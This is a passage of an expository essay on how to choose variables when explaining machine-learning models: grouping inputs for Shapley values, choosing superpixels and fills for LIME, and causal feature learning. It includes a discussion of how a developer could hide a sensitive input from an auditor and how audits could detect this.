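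The solution is to switch all of a categorical variable's columns together. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) proves that the group then gets the same attribution as the original variable, whereas the sum of the columns' separate attributions generally differs. Woodward's rule for separating variables also supports this, because "renter" and "owner" exclude each other, so their columns can't be set independently.

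Hwang and colleagues added up the columns for race. The importance of race often fell when they merged racial categories. On the insurance data, it fell almost to zero when they put White and Black people in one category. Merging categories removes information about race, but it also leaves fewer columns to add up, which may explain some of the drop.

Text raises a similar problem because language models process it in tokens, which are often parts of words. Imagine a spam filter that flags a message only if it contains both "free" and "cryptocurrency". If we use whole words, each gets 1/2 of the credit. If "cryptocurrency" consists of two tokens and the filter needs both, each of the three tokens gets 1/3, so "cryptocurrency" gets 2/3 in total. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) describes the same effect in payments for data, where one of two equally necessary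 contributors can raise their share from 1/2 to 2/3 by registering under two names.

Whole words are usually better than tokens, because readers rarely want to know how a model divides a word. Sentences are better for finding which part of a long document mattered. But they can be too coarse for a review that says "the food was not good", where a reader may want to know whether the "not" affected the model's output.

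### Correlated and derived inputs

Models often receive several inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as income before and after tax. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, point out that an explanation may then divide importance among these inputs so that each looks unimportant, even though together they matter a great deal. This is a practical problem for lenders because US rules require them to tell rejected credit applicants what contributed to the decision.

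Correlated inputs can also make explanations unstable when a developer retrains a model. One version may rely on income before tax and the next on income after tax, even though they make almost identical decisions. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups of inputs are independent of one another, two models with similar outputs will also have similar group attributions, so explanations by group are more stable when the model changes.

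Jullum and colleagues simulated ten inputs in three or five groups, with correlations from 0 to 0.9. For a linear model, stronger correlations between groups widened the gap between adding up the Shapley values of a group's inputs and computing one Shapley value for the whole group. The gap stayed small when only the inputs within each group were strongly correlated. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) compared ways of forming groups on four time-series datasets. Groups based on statistical dependence reflected what the model relied on more accurately than single inputs, random groups or groups based on simple correlation did.

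A model might use only one of two correlated inputs. If a lender's program reads income before tax and ignores income after tax, an applicant whose file contains an error needs to know which figure to correct, and a single score for "income" would not show this. Grouping correlated inputs makes sense for explaining a decision that would stay the same if the model were retrained, but it can hide which of them the current model uses.

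Derived inputs need more care, because some combinations are impossible. If a model receives payments, income and their ratio, switching them one at a time could produce an applicant with payments of 1,500, an income of 6,000 and a ratio of 46%. The model will still return an output, but we learn little from it about any real applicant. We can avoid this by switching all three together.

Jullum and colleagues similarly suggest scoring only the original sources of data when a model has many derived inputs. This also reduces computation, because the number of terms in the formula doubles with each extra input or group. Replacing 50 inputs with five groups reduces the work by a factor of more than ten trillion.

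### Could a developer hide a sensitive input?

The way an input's values are grouped can hide how much a model relies on that input. Hwang and colleagues imagine a company that uses age or race in its decisions and wants to conceal this from an auditor. Without changing its model, the company searches for age bins that make age look as unimportant as possible. In their tests, these bins usually lowered the apparent importance of age more than equally wide bins did.

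An auditor could check whether each person's attributions still add up to the model's original decision. On the income data, the attributions added up for 89% of people when age was grouped into two bins, and for about 95% with seven. When racial categories were merged instead, they added up for at least 98%, so an auditor would have detected very little this way.

An explanation can pass this check and still be badly wrong. Suppose a program that receives the ratio directly refuses an applicant with both a ratio of 46% and a recent bankruptcy. The ratio and the bankruptcy should each get 1/2 when the applicant is compared with someone who has neither problem. If the developer puts all ratios up to 50% in one bin, the ratio gets 0 and the bankruptcy gets 1. The attributions still add up to a refusal, so the explanation passes.

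A developer could also hide the effect of a sensitive input by putting it in a large group. To explain a model that predicts car insurance claims, Jullum and colleagues divide its inputs into personal information, driving record and details of the car. For a single mother of four, personal information increases the predicted risk most. They find this unsurprising because she has a long commute and two children who drive. But the group also includes her gender, her marital status and whether she is a single parent, and its score does not show which inputs mattered. They acknowledge that groups can disguise the contributions of individual inputs.

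Even regrouping other inputs can lower the bankruptcy's share. Merging payments and income reduced it from 2/3 to 1/2 for the applicant who had both problems, although the program still treated bankruptcy the same way.

The most direct defence is to test the sensitive input on its own. An auditor can change only the age of each of many applicants and count how often the decision changes. The developer's choice of groups does not affect this count. But the auditor needs access to the original ages and to the model as the company uses it, whereas the auditor in Hwang and colleagues' scenario receives only data that the company has already processed. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend that audits also examine how developers prepare the data.

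## Should an image decision be explained by pixels or by regions?

A neural network receives a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Nobody could use an explanation that listed them all, so many tools for explaining image classifiers group pixels into regions. This resembles grouping payments with income, except that a photograph has no ready-made inputs like "income", and someone has to decide where each region begins and ends.

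### How LIME explains an image

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME as a way to explain individual predictions of any model. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out how the version for images works with its default settings:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. A typical photograph yields about 60.
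2. Make 1,000 altered copies of the image. In each copy, hide every region with a probability of one half, by painting it in its own average colour.
3. Run the model on each copy and record its score for the class in question, such as the probability that the image shows a lion.
4. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original. A copy with 10% of its regions hidden has a weight of 0.98, one with half hidden has 0.50, and one with 90% hidden has 0.02.
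5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results: score ≈ β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_d z_d. Here d is the number of regions, and z_j is 1 if region j is visible and 0 if it is hidden.

Each coefficient β_j is the attribution of one region, and LIME usually highlights the five regions with the highest coefficients. If all the copies had equal weight, a region's coefficient would be the average score when the region is visible minus the average score when it is hidden.

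Garreau and Mardaoui checked what LIME does with a simple model, which gives a score of 1 if every pixel in a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If one region contains the whole shape, that region gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape spans p regions, each gets about 1/2^(p−1), because the model detects the shape only when the other p − 1 regions are visible too. Two regions get about 0.5 each, and four get about 0.125 each. A region that contains only a sliver of the shape gets as much as the others.

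The four coefficients add up to only 0.5. With Shapley values, the four regions would get 0.25 each and still add up to 1. So in LIME, cutting an object into pieces can make the whole object look less important.

### What can the explanation cite?

The linear model has one term for each region, so the explanation can't include anything smaller than a region. Two segmentations of the same photograph therefore produce explanations with different variables, even if the model being explained is the same.

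Treating each pixel as a variable would avoid the need to choose regions, but Pihlgren and Främling (2024) point out in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* that changing one pixel is unlikely to have much effect, because the information in an image generally lies in relationships between many pixels. A pixel may be a cause of the output in general, because it could change the output for a borderline image, without making any difference to the output for this one. Its effect is also unstable, because it depends on the pixels around it. LIME would work especially badly with single pixels. If the shape in the simple model had 100 pixels and LIME hid each of them independently, it would almost never leave the whole shape visible, so every pixel would get a score of about zero.

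A region can fail to be proportional in two ways. A region that combines a dog's ear with part of the sofa behind it includes irrelevant detail, and we can't tell from its score whether the ear or the sofa mattered. A region that covers only half the ear leaves out part of what the output depends on.

Standard segmentation algorithms make both mistakes because they group pixels by colour and position, without information about objects. Quickshift, LIME's default, links each pixel to nearby pixels in denser clusters of similar pixels. SLIC starts from evenly spaced centres, assigns each pixel to the centre closest in colour and position, then recalculates the centres.

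### Superpixels on scanned documents

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) reports that these algorithms were a poor fit for scanned documents. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. They then used LIME to explain the network's outputs for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and are often confused by the network. To hide a region, they painted it black.

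They compared Quickshift and SLIC with regions designed for documents, which were either boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text or the cells of a 4×4 grid. They also tried combinations in which a grid divided the part of the page outside the text boxes.

The comparison used four measures:

- *Run-to-run consistency* (not stability in Woodward's sense) is how similarly LIME ranks the regions when it runs again on the same document. A score of 1 means that the order is always the same, and 0 means that there is no relationship between the rankings.
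- *Fit* (R²) is the share of the variation in the network's scores that LIME's linear model reproduces.
- The *deletion test* hides regions one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, and records the network's score after each step. The result is the area under the curve of these scores. Lower is better, because hiding what mattered should make the score fall quickly.
- The *insertion test* starts with every region hidden and restores the highest-ranked regions first. Higher is better.

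Suppose there are four regions and the network's score starts at 0.9. If the score falls to 0.1 after the first deletion and to 0 after the second, the area is about 0.14. If the score is instead 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 after the four deletions, the area is about 0.56.

| Regions | Consistency | Fit | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
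| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and the rest of the page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and a 4×4 grid | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and a 10×10 grid | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and a 30×10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes did best on both the insertion and the deletion test. The 4×4 grid was the most consistent, but it did worse on the deletion test than text boxes or either kind of superpixel. (The study's discussion gives the grid's deletion score as 0.389, but its results table has 0.126.) Telnoff and colleagues suggest that large cells mix relevant content with irrelevant content. High consistency is therefore weak evidence that the regions are good variables. We would learn very little, for example, if LIME ranked the top half of a page above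 the bottom half every time.

Finer grids were less consistent because LIME had to estimate more coefficients from the same number of altered copies. The cells of a 4×4 grid can be hidden or shown in 65,536 ways, and those of a 300-cell grid in about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME's coefficients stabilize with enough copies, but the number that guarantees this grows with the seventh power of the number of regions, so doubling the regions multiplies it by 128. In practice, far fewer copies may be enough. Telnoff and colleagues tried between 100 and 8,000 copies and found that consistency rose with the number of copies, most quickly when there were few regions. So fine grids are inconsistent partly because computation is limited, and their inconsistency does not show that fine detail is irrelevant to the network's output.

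The text boxes' lead on the other tests should also be treated with some caution. Adding one more region for the rest of the page lowered the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179 and raised the deletion score from 0.031 to 0.359, even though the text boxes stayed the same. This is probably because painting most of a page black disrupts the network's output whatever text is visible. If so, text boxes did well partly because LIME left the background unchanged. Even the best fit was only 0.57, so much of the network's behaviour was not linear in any of these regions.

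### Finding the identification codes

Many documents in RVL-CDIP carry identification codes that differ by category. Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks rely on these codes in 25% to 50% of predictions, and that covering the codes makes even the best models much less accurate. Standard LIME explanations had failed to reveal this reliance.

In 15 of the 60 documents examined, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15. In the other ten, its average rank was about 39, and in one it was 71st, so someone who looked only at the highlighted regions would have missed it.

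This is good evidence that segmentation can hide a shortcut. But the researchers chose the 15 documents based on their text-box results, so they could not have found documents in which SLIC revealed a code that the text boxes missed.

Telnoff and colleagues think SLIC diluted the codes by merging them with the surrounding background. Merging alone doesn't seem enough to explain the low ranks, because hiding a region that contains the whole code still hides the code, even if it hides some background too. Splitting the codes across regions is a more plausible cause. If a code extends over four regions and the network needs all of it, each region's coefficient is about an eighth of what it would be if one region contained the whole code, and random error can then easily push it down the ranking.

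### Do regions that make sense to people match the model?

In an early comparison of segmentation algorithms, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) trained a network to detect malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells that the network classified correctly, they measured the overlap between LIME's top region and the area a person had marked as relevant, on a scale from 0 to 1. Quickshift scored 0.52 with its default settings and 0.89 after tuning. SLIC scored 0.96, and Compact-Watershed, which grows regions from chosen starting points, scored 0.98.

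The researchers tuned the algorithms to maximise this overlap, so the results show how well each can match a person's choice, not whether the network used the marked area. If the network had relied on a stain elsewhere in the image, a correct explanation would have received a low score.

*LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets people draw the regions themselves. Twenty people who tried the tool rated it above ordinary LIME on every question. But Hryniewska and colleagues warn that someone who does not notice a lesion in a medical image will not mark it. The identification codes would have posed the same problem, because few people would think to draw a box around one. Text-recognition software draws boxes around all the text it finds, whether or not anyone suspects that the text matters.

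LIMEcraft also lets people edit a region instead of hiding it. When the researchers changed the colour of one skin lesion, the network's top answer changed from a common mole (55% probability) to a benign keratosis (99.8%). This was one image, and the network was only about 65% accurate, but the example illustrates a general limit of explanations by region. They locate the important content but don't show whether its colour, shape or texture mattered.

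More recent tools draw regions around objects automatically. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) combined LIME with Segment Anything, a network trained to outline the objects in an image. A user can start with a whole car and then divide it into doors and windscreen if the car turns out to matter. *Beyond Pixels* compares Segment Anything on 100 photographs with four older algorithms, including Quickshift and SLIC, set to produce similar numbers of regions. Hiding the regions that LIME highlighted changed the classification of 72 photographs with Segment Anything, compared with 33 to 44 with the older algorithms. Keeping only the highlighted regions preserved the classification about as often with Segment Anything as with the older algorithms.

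Knab and colleagues also asked 87 people to rate explanations of 20 of the photographs from 1 to 5. Explanations that used Segment Anything averaged 4.16, and the others averaged between 1.99 and 3.25. The ratings measure how well the explanations fit people's intuitions, and Knab and colleagues acknowledge that intuitive explanations may not reflect how a model works. The result of hiding the regions is better evidence of how a model works, and it suggests that for ordinary photographs, whole objects are often close to what classifiers respond to.

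We can't choose regions by test scores alone. In *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026) studied a network that outlines the spleen and lymph nodes in CT scans. They compared whole organs, regular blocks, and blocks cut along organ boundaries. Regular blocks did best on most deletion-type tests, but some blocks covered the tissue the network was supposed to outline, so hiding them was bound to change the outline. They therefore say that comparing scores across different kinds of region is "not entirely fair".

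A doctor may instead want to know what misled the network. Blocks cut along organ boundaries were best at finding the causes of false outlines, after the researchers adjusted for differences in the range of scores. The study covered only eight scans, and no doctors assessed the explanations.

### Are pixel scores more accurate?

Pihlgren and Främling compared more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring methods on 1,000 photographs and three networks. To evaluate each combination, they computed two deletion curves, one removing the least important pixels first and the other removing the most important first, and subtracted the second curve's average score from the first's. A higher result is better.

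LIME's score calculation averaged 15.0% with a 7×7 grid and 17.4% with SLIC. Giving each pixel its own score raised these averages to 16.8% and 18.2%. Replacing LIME's calculation with that of SHAP or another method usually mattered less than the choice of regions, and the number of altered copies mattered more than either. When the copies hid random sets of regions, LIME's calculation scored 6.8% with 50 copies and 24.1% with 400.

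Pihlgren and Främling hid regions with soft edges and never changed a pixel on its own. They then scored each pixel by averaging the scores of the regions around it, weighted by how much hiding each region had altered that pixel. If hiding two regions altered a pixel equally, and the regions scored 0.6 and 0.2, the pixel would score 0.4. The result supports blurring the boundaries between regions, which makes sense if the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, but it does not show that individual pixels are better causal variables.

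Other methods do calculate a separate score for each pixel. *Integrated gradients* measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel while the image gradually changes from a blank or blurred version to the original. Garreau and Mardaoui show that if the model's output is a weighted sum of pixel values, a region's LIME score is just the sum of its pixels' contributions:

β_j = Σ λᵤ (ξᵤ − ξ̄ᵤ)

The sum runs over the pixels u in region j. λᵤ is the model's weight for pixel u, ξᵤ is the pixel's value, and ξ̄ᵤ is the value that replaces it when LIME hides the region. For such a model, region scores add no information to the pixel scores.

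LIME and integrated gradients agree less on large networks than on a very simple one. Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME's top five regions with the top five found by adding up integrated gradients over the same regions. They divided the number of regions on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.99 for the very simple network and 0.35 to 0.43 for three large ones, still far above the 0.05 expected by chance. Two lists that share three of their five regions would score 0.43. The gap between the methods resembles the one between adding and merging inputs in the loan program, since pixels, like payments and income, can matter jointly.

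Scattered pixels can still have large effects. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports a test in which removing the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients made the network's score fall faster at first than removing those chosen by two other methods. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways that people barely notice but that mislead a network. Those pixels are causes of the output, so pixel scores are useful for finding a network's weaknesses, even though a scatter of dots is a poor explanation of why the network classified an image as a lion.

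### What replaces a hidden region?

Painting a region black can affect the network's decision in two ways, much as a treatment can affect a patient both directly and through a placebo effect. Blacking out a dog's snout removes the snout, but it also adds a black shape, and the network may respond to that shape.

Jain, Salman and colleagues found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) that this happens often. When they blacked out random patches of photographs, a ResNet-50 tended to classify them as "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton". Once they had hidden a quarter of the image, most of the model's predictions had little to do with the original, and LIME hides about half. They also ran LIME with eight different fill colours, and the highlighted regions agreed barely more than randomly chosen ones would.

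Deletion tests have the same weakness. In Jain and colleagues' tests on the ResNet-50, removing randomly chosen regions changed the network's answers about as fast as removing those LIME had highlighted. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also concludes that scores fall in these tests partly because the altered images look unnatural. Telnoff and colleagues also used black patches and a ResNet-50, which may explain why Quickshift had a good deletion score but a very poor insertion score, as we would expect if scattered black patches lower the network's score wherever they are.

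Replacing a region with its average colour has the opposite problem, since it may hide too little. If the replacement is close to the original, the formula for β_j gives the region a score close to zero, however important the region is. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports that average colours hid less information than a single colour did, and that the problem grew with the number of regions, because smaller regions are more uniform.

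A third option is *inpainting*, in which another network fills the gap with plausible scenery. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) describe a photograph that a network classified as "band-aid". LIME ranked the band-aid as the most important region when it used inpainting, but not under any of eight rules for choosing a fill colour. Across 100 photographs, inpainting also did better on a test of how well the network recognised a crop around the highlighted regions. However, it took almost three times as long, and consistency between runs fell slightly, from 0.89 to 0.85.

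Inpainting can also go wrong. In one photograph, the second network rebuilt three rose hips from traces left at the edges of the gap, so the intervention removed almost nothing. Lindl and colleagues solved this by widening the gap by a few pixels, but then neighbouring regions overlap and LIME can no longer change them separately. The filling also depends on which other regions are hidden, so hiding region 12 is an ambiguous change, like setting total cholesterol to medium.

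Different fills may give different results partly because they test different contrasts. One fill compares the band-aid with bare skin, another compares it with a black square, and both results can be correct. Someone who wants to know why the network saw a band-aid probably has bare skin in mind, which favours inpainting. An explanation should always state what replaced the region.

Sometimes we can remove part of an image without putting anything in its place. Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave some patches out. The network then usually kept its original answer or gave a related one. Patches can't be left out with a ResNet, which needs a complete image, although training it on images with missing patches reduced the problem. To test explanation methods, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023, *FunnyBirds*) created artificial pictures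 of birds that a researcher can generate again without a part such as the beak. This is much closer to an ideal intervention than a black patch, but it works only for images we can generate from scratch.

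## Can the right granularity be found from the model itself?

Superpixels, grids and age bins all reflect someone's guess about which details matter. In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) proposed *causal feature learning*, which instead groups all the images that have the same effect on a target and treats each group as one value of a new variable.

The target can be any response to an image, such as whether a person presses a button. Two images, i and j, belong to the same *causal class* if showing either one would make the target T equally likely:

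P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j))

Here "man" means setting the image I without changing anything else. The pixels make up the new variable, as atoms make up a table, rather than causing it.

Given an image's causal class, no further detail about the image affects the target. If there are at least two classes, the new variable therefore satisfies conditional irrelevance by construction, and Woodward notes that the two ideas are similar. It is also the coarsest variable that does so. As Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) put it in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, any coarser grouping loses causal information and any finer one adds none. Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024) use the same grouping in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question* to identify the coarsest variable with determinate effects.

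### The causal coarsening theorem

In Chalupka and colleagues' main example, an image may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. Two hidden coin tosses decide which bars appear. A horizontal bar makes the target behaviour more likely. A vertical bar has no effect on the behaviour, but the coin toss that produces the bar also makes the behaviour more likely.

Suppose the behaviour has a 10% probability to start with, a horizontal bar adds 30 percentage points, and heads on the vertical-bar coin adds 40. If an experimenter chooses the image, the coin still lands heads half the time, whatever the image contains, so it adds 20 points on average:

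| Bars in the image | Probability of the behaviour when we only observe | Probability when we choose the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 30% |
| Vertical only | 50% | 30% |
| Horizontal only | 40% | 60% |
| Both | 80% | 60% |

The observational data divide the images into four groups, but there are only two causal classes: images with a horizontal bar and images without one. Each class consists of whole observational groups. According to the *causal coarsening theorem*, this is almost always the case, so if the target is equally probable given either of two images in observational data, the two images almost always have the same effect on it.

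The theorem can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. An experimenter can sort the images using existing records and then test one image from each group. That takes four tests here, whereas testing every possible black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels would take about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

The exceptions are exact coincidences. If heads added 30 points instead of 40, images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar would both go with a probability of 40%, although they have different effects. Any slight change in the numbers would separate them again. With limited data, near-coincidences matter too, because we may not be able to tell 40% from 41%. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the theorem to continuous variables by first sorting their values into bins, which someone still has to choose.

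### Testing the method

Chalupka and colleagues tested the method on computer-generated images of bars. They trained a small neural network to predict each image's effect, then used it to look for the smallest change to an image that should switch the effect on or off. If the network had learned the real cause, the altered images would have the intended effects.

At first, almost 40% of the alterations failed. The researchers added the results to the training data and repeated the process, and after 20 rounds about 6% failed. By then, the alterations added or removed horizontal bars and left vertical ones unchanged. The method can therefore separate a cause from a strong correlate, at least when the cause is as simple as a bar.

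The method in their later paper groups effects as well as causes, so the effect need not be fixed in advance. In a simulation of 100 neurons, a horizontal bar usually made some of the neurons fire together in a single pulse, and a vertical bar usually made them fire in a rhythm. The other neurons fired rhythmically half the time, whatever the image. Using 10,000 images, the method recovered the four kinds of image (horizontal bar, vertical bar, both or neither) and the four kinds of response (pulse, rhythm, both or neither). Grouping the recordings by how similar they looked would have split each kind of response in two, according to whether the other neurons were firing rhythmically.

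### What happens when the target is a model's output?

The method has a problem when we use it to explain a model that always gives the same output for the same input. The lending program refuses each possible application with probability 0 or 1, so there are exactly two causal classes: the applications it refuses and those it accepts. For an image classifier, the classes might be the images it labels "lion" and all other images.

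These classes are the model's *decision regions*, the sets of inputs that receive the same output. No hidden factor affects the output except through the input, so the observational groups are already the same as the causal classes, and the coarsening theorem doesn't help.

The description "the application was one of those that the program refuses" is perfectly proportional to refusal, but it explains nothing. The replies to the objection about lumped causes do not clearly exclude it, because an application can have only one complete set of details, which makes the possible sets alternatives, like scarlet and crimson, rather than independent circumstances.

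The problem is how the group is described, since "the ratio is over 40% or there is a recent bankruptcy" picks out exactly the same applications. Someone who knows this rule can work out what would happen to a new application, whereas someone who knows only that the program refuses certain applications would have to run it. Woodward's requirement that an explanation *exhibit* a dependence is therefore a reason to reject the empty description. The example with the bars avoids the problem only because people can look at the images in a class and recognise what they share.

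We can learn more by grouping only part of the input. Suppose we put two combinations of payments and income in the same class if they lead to the same outcome whatever the applicant's bankruptcy record. If the possible outcomes are refusal and the four interest rates, this produces five classes, which are the program's five ratio bands. Because bankruptcy remains a separate variable, we can tell whether an applicant's finances or their bankruptcy led to a refusal.

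So someone can find the right granularity from the program's behaviour without knowing that it calculates a ratio. But they still have to decide which inputs to keep apart, then notice that payments divided by income describes the classes. Both steps are much harder when the input is a photograph, because no pixel has a fixed meaning.

A more detailed explanandum, such as a classifier's exact score instead of its label, does not solve the problem either. Each class then contains the images with one particular score. There may be almost as many classes as images, and "the image was one of those that score 0.83" is no more helpful.

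### Using features that people can understand

One remedy is to consider only variables that people already understand. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, use an existing algorithm to search for causes of a network's output among features that people have labelled in images, such as a bird's wing shape. The algorithm checks which features are still correlated with the output once it accounts for others, and sorts them into causes, possible causes and mere correlates.

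They first tried this on 5,000 artificial images in which vertical bars and circles made a behaviour more likely, and circles also made rectangles more common. They trained a network to predict the behaviour, then left circles off the list of features because real lists are often incomplete. The algorithm identified vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's output. It classified rectangles as sharing a hidden cause with the output rather than causing it, which suggested that the list was missing a feature.

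They also studied a network that sorted birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy. Of 26 features, wing shape and wing pattern were the most consistent causes or possible causes across 50 resamplings of the data. For a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, three of the seven features stood out, including fluid around the lungs. LIME and SHAP, which explain by region, highlighted much of the bird or lung. Explanations by feature have an advantage here, because a wing's shape and pattern occupy the same pixels, so highlighting those pixels cannot show which one mattered.

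The method explains how a network behaves across many images, not why it gave one output. It also infers causes from correlations, although anyone who can edit the images can test a feature directly. Sani and colleagues mention a study that tested a skin cancer detector this way, by comparing its results on the same images with and without violet highlighting. The highlighting significantly affected how likely the detector was to classify a lesion as cancerous.

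As with regions drawn by hand, the method can't identify a cause that nobody listed. Sani and colleagues also assume that the listed features do not determine one another, so we could not list payments, income and their ratio together and let the algorithm choose among them.

### Grouping by what the user wants

Kinney and Watson (2020) object in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* that causal feature learning ignores people's aims. In an imaginary example much like Kinney and Lombrozo's, 2.6% of people who smoke Marlboros die before 50, compared with 2.4% of people who smoke other brands. The original method keeps the brands separate because their effects are not exactly the same. Yet it merges dying before 50 with dying after 90, because the two are equally likely for each smoking habit.

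Their version adds a *utility function*, which assigns a number to how much a person values each combination of action and outcome. This version merges two actions if both are the best available or if neither is. In the example, not smoking has an expected value of about 1,947, smoking Marlboros 1,772 and smoking another brand 1,729, so the two brands are merged because neither is the best choice. It merges two outcomes only if the person values them equally whichever action they take, so early and late deaths stay separate.

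This rule does not merge actions because they are similar. Suppose an offer at 8% is worth 500 to the refused applicant and one at 7% is worth 600, but reducing monthly payments has a cost:

| Reduction in payments | New ratio | Outcome | Cost | Net value | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | refusal | 0 | 0 | not best |
| 100 | 44% | refusal | 50 | −50 | not best |
| 300 | 40% | loan at 8% | 150 | 350 | best |
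| 800 | 30% | loan at 7% | 400 | 200 | not best |

The rule puts a reduction of 800, which gets the loan approved, in the same group as doing nothing. The rule is enough for an applicant who wants to know what to do, but it explains the refusal poorly.

Kinney and Watson tried the method on 13,140 weeks of wind and sea temperature records from the Pacific. The original method found four wind patterns, including a westerly one that leads to the warm seas of El Niño. They then gave their version a utility function that strongly favoured temperatures near 26°C. It clearly separated only one pattern from the rest, an extreme form of the westerly wind.

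They consider the objection that such a method merely "regurgitates the interests of an arbitrary agent", and reply that scientific discovery is always directed at some goal. The reply seems fair, since the result also depends on how the wind affects the sea. But adding a goal does not remove the problem of decision regions. If an applicant wants any offer at all and doesn't mind what has to change to get one, the best actions are those that lead to an offer, so the method reproduces the program's decision regions.

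### Requiring coarse and fine models to agree

*Abstracting Causal Models* requires coarse and fine models to work the same way under the allowed interventions. This condition alone does not exclude the empty explanation either, because a coarse model whose only cause variable is "the program refuses applications like this" will always match the program.

The requirement becomes more useful if the coarse model also has to match the steps inside the program. Suppose the coarse model has separate variables for the ratio and for bankruptcy. We can pause the program after it calculates a ratio of 46%, change it to 38% and let the program continue. The coarse model predicts an offer, and the program makes one. The empty model has no variable for the ratio, so it makes no prediction about this change.

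To do the same with a neural network, we would have to find the internal numbers that play the role of the ratio, if there are any. Someone also has to propose the coarse model before anyone can test it. Agreement under intervention is therefore better for checking a choice of variables than for finding one.

Exact agreement may also be too strict a requirement. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, allow the coarse model to match the fine one only approximately. For example, if 10% of applicants have a recent bankruptcy and 60% independently have a ratio over 40%, a model that ignores bankruptcy is wrong about 4% of applicants. Kinney and Watson point out that this approach does not consider what the coarse model is for. A 4% error rate might be acceptable to someone studying the lender's overall policy, but not to an applicant whose only problem is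 a bankruptcy.

### Choosing image regions automatically

Some recent tools adjust the regions of an image while they explain it. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, do this in three steps:

1. Start with single pixels and keep merging neighbouring regions, preferring pairs that are similar in colour, small and compact. This produces a tree, with the whole image at the top and single pixels at the bottom.
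2. Starting at the top, hide different regions, run the model and calculate each region's Owen value.
3. Split the region with the highest total attribution into its two parts, and repeat until a fixed number of model runs is used up.

The explanation therefore becomes finer where the model's output seems to depend most on the image. LIME keeps the regions it starts with, even if they are bad.

Good regions also save computation. Exploring every branch of a balanced tree to depth d takes on the order of 4ᵈ model runs, or about a thousand for five levels and a million for ten. SHAP's standard tool for images halves rectangles regardless of what they contain, so it may need many cuts to isolate an object. Rashid and colleagues found that their method located objects in photographs with fewer runs than other Shapley-based methods. Participants in a 20-person study preferred its explanations.

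The rule for splitting regions is only a rough guide to the right granularity. If one half of a region raises the score by 0.3 and the other half lowers it by 0.3, the total is zero, and the method may never separate them. The method may also keep splitting an important region after the extra detail has stopped being useful, because it stops when it reaches its limit on model runs, not when the remaining detail is conditionally irrelevant. The possible cuts depend only on the image's colours and shapes, not on the model.

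*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) presents a method that finds large regions by detecting edges, then uses attributions to help decide which pixels to merge into smaller ones. The method also requires the large and small regions to fit together consistently. On five image datasets and one tabular dataset, it produced more accurate attributions than earlier versions of SHAP and took less time.

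One reason to use groups is that a pixel may matter only in rare combinations with others, which makes its own score small and hard to estimate. This is a better argument than their suggestion that each pixel in a region might make no difference, whichever of the others are visible, even though the region as a whole matters. That part of their argument is mistaken, because we could then reveal the pixels one at a time without ever changing the output, so the whole region would make no difference either.

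Both tools avoid the problem of decision regions because they consider only patches of a single image, not sets of whole images.
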